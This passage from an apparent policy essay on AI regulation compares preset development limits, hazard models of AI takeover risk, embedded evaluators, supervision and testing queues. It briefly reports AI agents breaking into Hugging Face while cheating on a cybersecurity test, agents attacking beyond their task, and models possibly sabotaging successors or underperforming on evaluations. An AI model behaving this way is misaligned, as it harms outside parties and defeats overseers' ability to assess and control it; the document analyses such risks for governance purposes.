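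Kydland and Prescott's case for commitment still partly holds. Developers in any industry plan years ahead, so it helps them to know when the rules may change and on what grounds. But Laffont and Tirole's objection also applies here, because a regulator cannot commit to responses it cannot yet describe. It could still commit to a procedure for revising the rules, as Schrepel proposes.

Kydland and Prescott's exception for emergencies then matters much more than it did in monetary policy. Regulators could keep a timetable for routine requirements, such as testing duties and reporting formats, but let officials suspend a release or a training run at any time if they find a serious danger. This would keep most of the benefits of lag where mistakes are recoverable. However, a developer with nothing to gain from slanting its routine reports could still gain a great deal by withholding an incident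 report that might trigger a suspension.

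## The case for fixing limits before the evidence is in

An emergency power to suspend a training run works only if officials find the danger before it causes a catastrophe. Supporters of preset limits think counting on this is reckless. They argue that if a mistake would be permanent, a limit must bind developers before the regulator knows how dangerous the technology is, and should stay in force while the regulator finds out.

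The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) applies this argument to American AI companies. The group, which forecasts AI development, mainly fears that AI systems will permanently take control from people. Nobody could learn from such a failure and try again, so the group wants experts to judge each company's risk in advance. It also warns against waiting for an agreed sign of danger, such as the "Automated Coder", an AI that does all of a company's software engineering. Developers might already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone accepted that they had built one.

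Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, holds part of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He cited AI systems that now help build their successors, and OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Because laws take time to pass, he wanted companies to start setting common standards voluntarily.

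In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed, replying in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. They disagree partly about how much a year of research can improve safety.

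### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project proposes four limits, starting with the easiest to introduce. The first is a pause during which companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile training data, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

Its second proposal sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. A company might relabel its capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the group would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals.

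A third option would let companies use AI for research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This lag matters most if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little. The rule would also delay when a model capable of sabotage could influence its successor's training.

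The last proposal is a risk ceiling. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The government might require each company to stay below 1% a month. A company could comply by slowing down, choosing a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. The group would prefer a well-run ceiling to the other three limits, which it regards as imperfect proxies for risk. It admits that 1% is enormous; American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

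### Two sources of hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline that stops a rival from overtaking. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

His model follows one developer from the Automated Coder to an AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the developer gives 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up its capability research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

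Danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given ability, and it builds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. If h is the state hazard per month, k the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v the pace of progress and S the stock of safety knowledge, the total hazard per month is

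(h + kv)e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Without safety knowledge, slower development would spread the same steps over more months, so the total step hazard would stay the same and the total state hazard would rise. Therefore, in this model, slowing down helps mainly because it gives safety research more time.

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In that example, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regime of risk assessments lowers the risk to about 40%. If American companies stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

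Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75, and a 40% chance corresponds to 0.511. Each month of safety research, at its usual 5% of compute, would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months would then reduce the hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and operating the first model during the pause would add 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

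Gan calls this the fitted productivity. It is an estimate based on judgements that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example" while saying it was highly uncertain, and on his own assumption about what kind of pause would produce them.

### Can a regulator promise both?

With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The unprotected hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

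If the developer put all its compute into safety research, it would use 20 times its usual share but learn only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. At the fitted productivity, each halving would then take 2.9 months, and all of them together about

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

The deadline says that no milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than at full speed, so development may take at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. Gan's unrounded figure for the halvings is 17.2 months. If safety research were less productive, they would take longer, and they would no longer fit into 30 months once productivity fell below

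17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

of the fitted value. At half the fitted productivity they would take more than 34 months, and no tax, quota or pause could keep both promises.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, since it leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan's learn-then-replay policy also completes development. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the other seven-eighths for safety research, and every milestone arrives exactly a year late.

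This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because step hazard doubles the danger at the last milestone, which requires one more halving. Repeating the path also uses compute, which slows learning slightly.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it promise both? | Loss of AI services over five years |
|---|---|---|
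| Below 0.57 | No | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 (the fitted value) | Yes | 4.1% |

At a research productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. At full speed, the chance is 75% at the fitted productivity and would be higher if research were less productive, reaching 93.5% at half the fitted value.

Customers lose 13% of services over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months, which few commercial developers could survive without outside money. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, developers could follow a less disruptive version, spending only 7.5 months on safety research alone and serving customers during the remaining 18 months. This version would also leave a risk of about 8% at the fitted productivity.

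The promise is harder to keep if safety methods go out of date. If half of what researchers learned from the first model no longer applied to the last, learn-then-replay would need a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the fitted value. When the technology develops more slowly, the promise is easier to keep but gives up more services. If full-speed development took 36 months, the policy would work with a productivity of 0.59 or higher, but it would give up 43% of five-year services.

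Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower figure doesn't change his thresholds, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If he instead kept the ceiling at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25%, the unprotected hazard would be only about 12 times the ceiling. The halvings would take about 10.5 months, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35.

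### Why an early pause is worth more

In this scenario, three-quarters of the total hazard at full speed falls in the last three months. The monthly hazard starts at 0.0047, passes the ceiling in the fourteenth month and reaches 1.2 at the end. A regulator that waited for the hazard to pass the ceiling would have less than five months to notice, make a rule and enforce it.

Stopping late can also be dangerous in itself, since developers would be operating a powerful model while they waited. Gan values an extra month of delay as the later hazard that a month of research removes, minus the hazard of standing still. At the start, with the usual share of compute for safety, this is

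0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

A pause is less valuable later because less hazard remains for research to reduce and standing still is more dangerous. Its value falls to zero shortly before the end of the sixteenth month, after which a pause would do more harm than good. In the model, however, the developer cannot switch off its current AI during the pause. The AI Futures Project would want a company to do so if it caught an AI misbehaving, and that would make a late pause much less dangerous.

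The group also argues that slowing down late is more valuable, because more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Gan tests this by varying the start date of a 12-month pause that moves compute from capability research to safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start is after about nine months. Starting then lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting at once. With only one of these changes, starting at once is best or very nearly best. A regulator unsure when to start therefore loses little by starting early, at least in these cases.

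### How the four limits compare

Gan also simulates the AI Futures Project's four limits and adds a pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, as Amodei's argument suggests. He adjusts each limit so that it delays development by at most a year. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each, assuming a 75% chance at full speed.

| Limit | Fitted productivity | Half of it | A quarter of it |
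|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 96% | over 99% |
| Lag on models used for research | 68% | 81% | 87% |

The first two do best because they move compute into safety research early. The risk ceiling does surprisingly badly because the simulated developer ignores it until the hazard reaches it, then slows down just enough to stay within it. The developer may then operate a dangerous model close to the limit for many months. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would still produce a 77% chance of catastrophe.

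Learn-then-replay obeys the same ceiling and also delays development by a year, but it leaves a risk of only 2% at the fitted productivity. The result therefore depends heavily on how a developer chooses to comply. A regulator could remove much of this freedom by limiting the total hazard over the whole period as well as the hazard in each month.

The ranking would change if safety research became more productive as compute grew. The ceiling would then leave a risk of about 1%, compared with 4% under minimum compute shares, which supports the AI Futures Project's preference. But minimum shares are safer for a regulator that does not know which case it faces, since they lower the risk substantially in all ten versions of the technology that Gan tries.

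A ceiling and minimum compute shares also fail in different ways. If safety research turns out to be half as productive as expected, a developer that keeps to the original ceiling falls 25 months behind its full-speed schedule. Minimum compute shares cause a one-year delay however productive the research is, but they leave more danger when it is weak.

### When slowing down adds danger

If safety research achieved nothing, some of these limits would make a catastrophe more likely. Minimum compute shares would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points and the lag would raise it by 16.8, because the developer would spend more time operating dangerous models without learning how to make them safer. Amodei replies that present models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. This gives reason to expect some progress, but a regulator can't tell from it whether productivity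 is above 0.69.

A pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieved nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the most dangerous stages faster and spends less time in each. This result depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If a sudden jump in ability is more dangerous than the same gain made gradually, the compute that accumulates during a pause could make the period after it more dangerous.

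The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly in the case of a long international agreement, whose collapse could release years of accumulated computing power at once. Less would accumulate during a domestic pause of a few months. A regulator could also reduce the danger by continuing to limit capability research after the pause ends, as learn-then-replay does.

### Rivals at home and abroad

Slowing down may let someone else take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could also speed up again if China came close. Amodei would try to protect the lead by restricting chip exports and strengthening defences against model theft.

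These replies support a delay of only about a year. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, so he considers an international agreement necessary. If he is right about the time required, a domestic limit can reduce the danger but not make it very small.

American developers also compete with each other. In a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that share the danger of a catastrophe while each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a company because it receives its payoff sooner, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning improves. The company counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if this lowers its own model's hazard by at least

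3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

If the three companies chose one speed together, one of them would still win the prize, so they would accept the delay for a reduction in risk of just 0.25%. They finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, and in 69 months with a 6% chance under a common rule.

If only one company slows to the common rule's pace, the benefit is much smaller. Its rivals cut the share of compute they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would bring. The common rule is itself much less effective if foreign competition limits the delay to 12 months. The risk is then 47%, assuming safety research stays at 5% of compute.

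Developers also respond when a rule limits only part of their work. In the model, if the government requires every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety research and sets no other limit, the companies raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute and leave none for customers. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits capability research. This supports the AI Futures Project's plan to combine a minimum share of compute for safety with a minimum share for customers, since the two minimums together leave little compute for racing.

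Gan finds that one way to end the race without a speed limit is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But foreign rivals would read the findings too, and a company could keep some of its research private.

The size of these effects depends on how strongly the market rewards speed. Gan set the strength of that reward so that racing companies would use half their compute for capability research, so the model is not evidence that competition really is this strong. The common rule also maximises the companies' payoffs without counting what customers lose by waiting. But restraint by one company still falls far short of a common rule when he makes that restraint less drastic, and a common rule still lowers the risk from 25% to about 4% when he assumes that racing is less dangerous.

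### What a preset limit still has to learn

A limit fixed in advance still requires evidence. A risk ceiling requires someone to estimate the hazard every month, and no instrument can measure the chance of an event that has never happened. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to call their models safe, and it doubts that any institution could easily withstand that pressure. A hostile government could also use the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked.

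Developers would gain a lot from a low estimate of the hazard. If assessors estimated it at half its true value, a developer would have to halve it one fewer time. At the fitted productivity, this would save 2.9 months of work using all the developer's compute, and the true hazard could reach twice the ceiling.

Compute shares are easier to check, but auditors would still need to know what the compute is for. The AI Futures Project would also raise or lower the minimum shares based on how capable the models are, which gives companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. It would relax the risk ceiling if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

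These proposals therefore resemble adaptive speed limits, which also hold developers back until evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator moves its cap whenever a new finding alters the balance of benefits and harms. By contrast, a preset risk ceiling is, in Kydland and Prescott's terms, a rule that responds to evidence. It keeps the acceptable danger fixed, and new evidence changes only how soon a developer can advance without exceeding it.

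Gan's regulator most needs evidence about safety research itself, including how much it reduces hazard and how well its results carry over to stronger models. Developers do much of this research and would benefit from exaggerating its success. If the regulator wrongly accepted that the research's productivity was at least the fitted value, it would approve the cheaper plan, with 7.5 months of initial safety work. If the true productivity were 0.69, the hazard at the end of that plan would be about four times the ceiling.

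## The case for building a faster regulator

Gan's regulator may approve the wrong plan because it depends on developers for its evidence about safety research. Advocates of a faster regulator would let officials or outside experts collect that evidence themselves. They blame regulators' lag on yearly reports, definitions fixed in statute and too few technical staff, all of which they think governments could change. Their proposals would speed up different steps of the regulatory loop, and they disagree about who should be able to act on a worrying finding.

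### Continuous supervision

Bank supervision offers a useful precedent. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors can demand internal documents, attend meetings and question staff between reports. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. An AI supervisor with similar powers could read safety test results as they came in, inspect records of how a company used its unreleased models, and repeat any test with a surprising result.

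Supervision would mainly shorten the evidence lag. A supervisor who saw the raw results might also find constant understatement that firms' reports alone cannot reveal. If the law let supervisors delay or reverse a release, supervision could also shorten the rule lag, because they could act within days under a rule already in force.

Such close attention is expensive, but there are few companies to watch. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. Giving each a team as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 100 people in all.

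A developer could respond by keeping awkward subjects out of writing. Bank staff may not use private messaging for work, so that supervisors can read what they write, but staff can still talk in person. A team of 20 cannot read everything, so it relies on the company's summaries. And if candid records lead to stricter demands, the ratchet effect returns. Supporters reply that the developer and the supervisor will deal with each other for years. A supervisor who suspects concealment can order longer and more expensive inspections, which gives the developer a reason to cooperate.

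A supervisor can collect evidence daily and still revise routine requirements on a published timetable, so continuous supervision need not mean constant rule changes.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo says a test of the final model could not have caught this behaviour because it arose much earlier in development.

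In September Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said on 15 October that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work there: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

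The terms of METR's position at Anthropic and Apollo Research's position at OpenAI differ a good deal. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe METR's position. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* are the main accounts of Apollo's.

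| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed safety claims, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic may redact a few kinds of information | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
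| Start | By 15 October 2026 | No date given in the announcement |

Evidence can take months to reach the public even when reviewers have deep access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR saw a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A government that waited for this review would have learned of that possibility almost four months late.

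METR can publish such a finding, but it cannot make Anthropic act on it. A bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers, whereas an embedded evaluator depends on public pressure or the company's judgement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole effort "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on development decisions.

Evaluators also depend on the company for access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded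 evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Apollo's right to publish is similarly limited. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but a regulator would still have to find out what it was.

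Employees may become more guarded too. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for what it called violations of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) or said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. That fear would make evaluators less useful whatever the reason for the dismissals.

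Evaluators also become dependent on a developer when it pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. A law could remove much of this dependence by giving evaluators a right of access and funding them through a levy on all developers.

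### Rules that cover companies

A regulator also loses time when a new way of building models makes a rule's coverage obsolete. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would apply the rules to large developers rather than to models, such as any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. The rules could then cover everything the company does that creates risk, including how it guards its algorithms and uses unreleased models.

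Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when given more computing time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

A regulator could revise such a threshold, but it would first have to decide what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a rule should count the compute developers use to generate training data with other models or to restart failed runs, and whether it should cover a small model because a large one helped design it. Each answer would take time to write, and developers could plan their training around it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out a related problem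 that already exists under the EU's AI Act, where it is often unclear when a modified model becomes a new one that must meet all the Act's requirements.

Covering companies based on their spending shortens the rule lag by making some of these revisions unnecessary. A developer can redesign a model to use less training compute, but would find it much harder to compete at the frontier on a small budget. It might split its spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to combine the spending of companies under common control.

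A small firm could still build a dangerous model cheaply. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its R1 system, far below the $100 million at which SB 1047 would have applied. A company's yearly spending is harder to keep low than the cost of one run, because it also includes failed experiments and other models, but no spending threshold will catch every capable developer.

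Deciding which companies the rules cover also doesn't give anyone the power to act. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should require, so a legislature would still have to decide who may inspect a covered company or stop its work.

METR has tried assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company is about to release a model, so it could detect dangers that arise between releases. However, the developers decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose.

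### Private regulators and a public registry

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes regulatory markets, in which private companies develop and sell regulation as a service. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The private regulator can act against a developer, and the government can withdraw the regulator's licence. Regulatory markets should shorten the rule lag, because a private regulator could change its tests without waiting for a legislature or public agency.

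Similarly, the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

A developer's obvious response is to choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator earns 10 a year and values each year's income at 0.9 times that of the year before. Its income after this year is worth 90 today. If leniency would attract another client worth 4 this year, leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 4/90, or about 4.4%. A government that can count incidents might be able to raise the chance above that. It would have more trouble with a danger that has never caused an incident, because a lenient regulator's record would look as good as a strict one's. Officials would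 have to repeat some of the private regulators' tests, or assign each developer a regulator instead of letting it choose.

Khan doubts that frontier AI needs private assessors. Governments use them when officials have too many assessments to carry out themselves, as when private firms check cloud services for American federal agencies. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

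Hadfield's proposed registry would speed up enforcement. Before offering a frontier model in a country, a developer would have to tell the government confidentially how it trained and tested the model and what it knew about the risks. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. If a serious danger appeared, the government could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Software could check the registration each time a customer used the model.

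A registry could cut the time between a finding and enforcement to hours. But a developer that expects to lose its registration if it honestly discloses a danger has a reason not to look for one. Hadfield would penalise incomplete or fraudulent filings, which deters a developer from hiding a test result but not from skipping the test. The registry would therefore work better alongside supervisors who can order tests.

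### Light rules now, stronger powers later

Winter and Bullock use the term "radical optionality" for a strategy of avoiding strict rules now while building the government's ability to regulate later. They think that a technology as important as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what dangers it will bring. A government that waits until it knows the dangers will start too late, because it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers.

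Advocates of a faster regulator would begin with reporting duties, whistleblower protection, independent audits and a well-funded testing agency. The burden can be small. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. Winter and Bullock would spend public money almost without limit on such preparations, because they think even a small chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost.

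Reporting shortens the evidence lag immediately, while powers drafted in advance shorten the rule lag later, especially if they include conditional rules that take effect when a stated event occurs. A legislature could also let an agency define which models or companies count as frontier. After DeepSeek's cheap training run, an agency with that power could have updated a cost threshold much faster than California could have passed a new law.

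In the first stage, though, nobody may have the power to stop a dangerous project. A developer could keep its reported results just below the threshold for the second stage, or lobby against that stage when it came. Wansley's account of emerging industries suggests that such lobbying becomes more effective as an industry grows. Supporters of preset limits would add that a catastrophe might happen before the second stage is triggered.

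Winter and Bullock argue that governments have been bad at predicting technology, so early limits may target the wrong danger. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also think far stricter measures, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. So someone who wants such a ban can support reporting and testing in the meantime.

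### When the evaluator runs out of time

A faster regulator may still be too slow for the number of models it has to test, and the law must specify what happens then. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

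Suppose 10 models arrive each quarter and CAISI can test 6. If models are released when CAISI misses its deadline, 4 go out untested every quarter. If developers must keep waiting, the queue grows by 4 models every quarter. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as a middle course. The table shows the first year under each default, assuming CAISI tests the oldest filings first and the extension lasts one quarter and ends in release.

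| Default after a missed deadline | Tested | Released untested | Waiting at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Wait until tested | 24 | 0 | 16 |
| Wait one more quarter, then release | 24 | 6 | 10 |

The extension only postpones the problem. By the fourth quarter, developers are again releasing 4 untested models a quarter, and every new model also waits an extra quarter. Extensions work when the overload is temporary. If a quarter with 10 models is followed by one with 2, CAISI can test all 12 by the end of the second quarter, whereas 4 would have gone out untested under immediate release.

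Blocking models until they are tested does more harm as the queue grows. With 16 models waiting, a new arrival waits about eight months for its test. Suppose one model in 100 has a danger that testing would reveal in time, and each quarter of delay loses society 1 unit of benefit per model. Blocking a model for one quarter is then worthwhile if the danger would do more than 100 units of harm, but blocking it for eight months is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about 267 units. This favours blocking models whose failure could be catastrophic and giving the rest a quicker route. It also favours paying for more testers, because whether models are blocked by default would seldom matter if CAISI could test 10 a quarter.

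Developers would respond differently to each default. If a model could be released whenever CAISI missed its deadline, a company could file six minor variants along with a dangerous model. CAISI would then have 16 models to test instead of 10. If it chose 6 at random, the dangerous model's chance of escaping a test would rise from 40% to 62.5%. OpenAI's blueprint would limit this by setting thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. A law could also pause the deadline while CAISI waits for a developer to answer its questions.

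If missed deadlines blocked release, extra filings would delay a company's own products, though a company already selling a model might welcome a queue that delayed its rivals. Developers would have reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, but also to press its staff to finish quickly. Under release by default, they lose nothing when the agency is understaffed. Khan's main criticism is that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI had the least capacity.

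OpenAI has answered some of these concerns. Under its proposal, evaluation would become mandatory only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. OpenAI also wants several sources of expertise, so that no single office controls every release. These safeguards would suit harms that people can correct afterwards, but not disasters that no published warning or lawsuit could undo.

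Both defaults apply only to release, so a company could still use an untested model internally, where Apollo Research thinks some of the worst dangers may arise. OpenAI's blueprint therefore adds periodic outside assessments of the most capable developers, including their internal use of models.

### What binds developers at present

None of these mechanisms yet has the force of federal law. According to Khan, the White House's June 2026 executive order focuses on voluntary clearance before release. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, includes incident reporting and implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal goes further than OpenAI's and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

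On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord was still influencing companies in November, when ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord. On 28 November Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments because nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them, but he thought they fell short of Altman's pledge.

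A new federal law could lengthen the lag if it replaced state laws before the federal government was ready to take over their work. OpenAI wants a complete federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could write the clause replacing those laws quickly, while methods for measuring the new risks might take years. If the clause took effect first, California's law on frontier developers would lose its force before CAISI could do the work meant to replace it.

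### Discretion, staff and capture

Speed also has legal limits. Before an American agency changes a binding rule, it must normally publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. Khan defends these steps because open consultation makes it harder for one company to steer the agency, and firms need to know what to plan for. Winter and Bullock accept that giving an agency unsupervised control over questions of great economic and political importance could be unconstitutional. They would narrow the agency's powers and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House.

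Consultation is slow, so an agency could also consult in advance on a conditional rule that specifies a trigger and a response. Later, it would only have to establish that the trigger had occurred. A developer might dispute that finding in court, so the rule would work best with a trigger that is easy to verify, such as an unauthorised break-in by a company's agents.

A regulator may find it harder to get staff than legal authority. Khan thinks that $100 million a year would cover the computing for tests, which is cheap compared with training, but that specialists are scarce and companies pay them far more than governments do. If 100 specialists cost $500,000 each, they would take half that budget. Faster hiring rules would not close the gap in pay. There are also few embedded evaluators. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu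 Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them, and may hope to return. Every design here therefore runs a serious risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Continuous supervision may increase that risk, because examiners who see a firm's staff every day can start to share their outlook. Cooling-off periods and rules against examining a former employer would help, but they would also make recruitment even harder.

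Developers can also influence an agency by helping to write its tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, using figures that the developers supply. Khan accepts that the agency needs their expertise but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. A second team could repeat a sample of each supervisor's tests, so that a bad result could not stay hidden for long if an examiner was friendly with the company.

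## How long rules take, and how much AI changes meanwhile

A faster regulator is worth its cost and the risk of capture only if ordinary lawmaking is too slow for AI. The dates in recent AI laws show how long rules have taken. It is harder to say how much the danger grew in the meantime, because the best-known measure of AI progress tracks what models can do rather than the harm they might cause.

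### From first draft to enforcement

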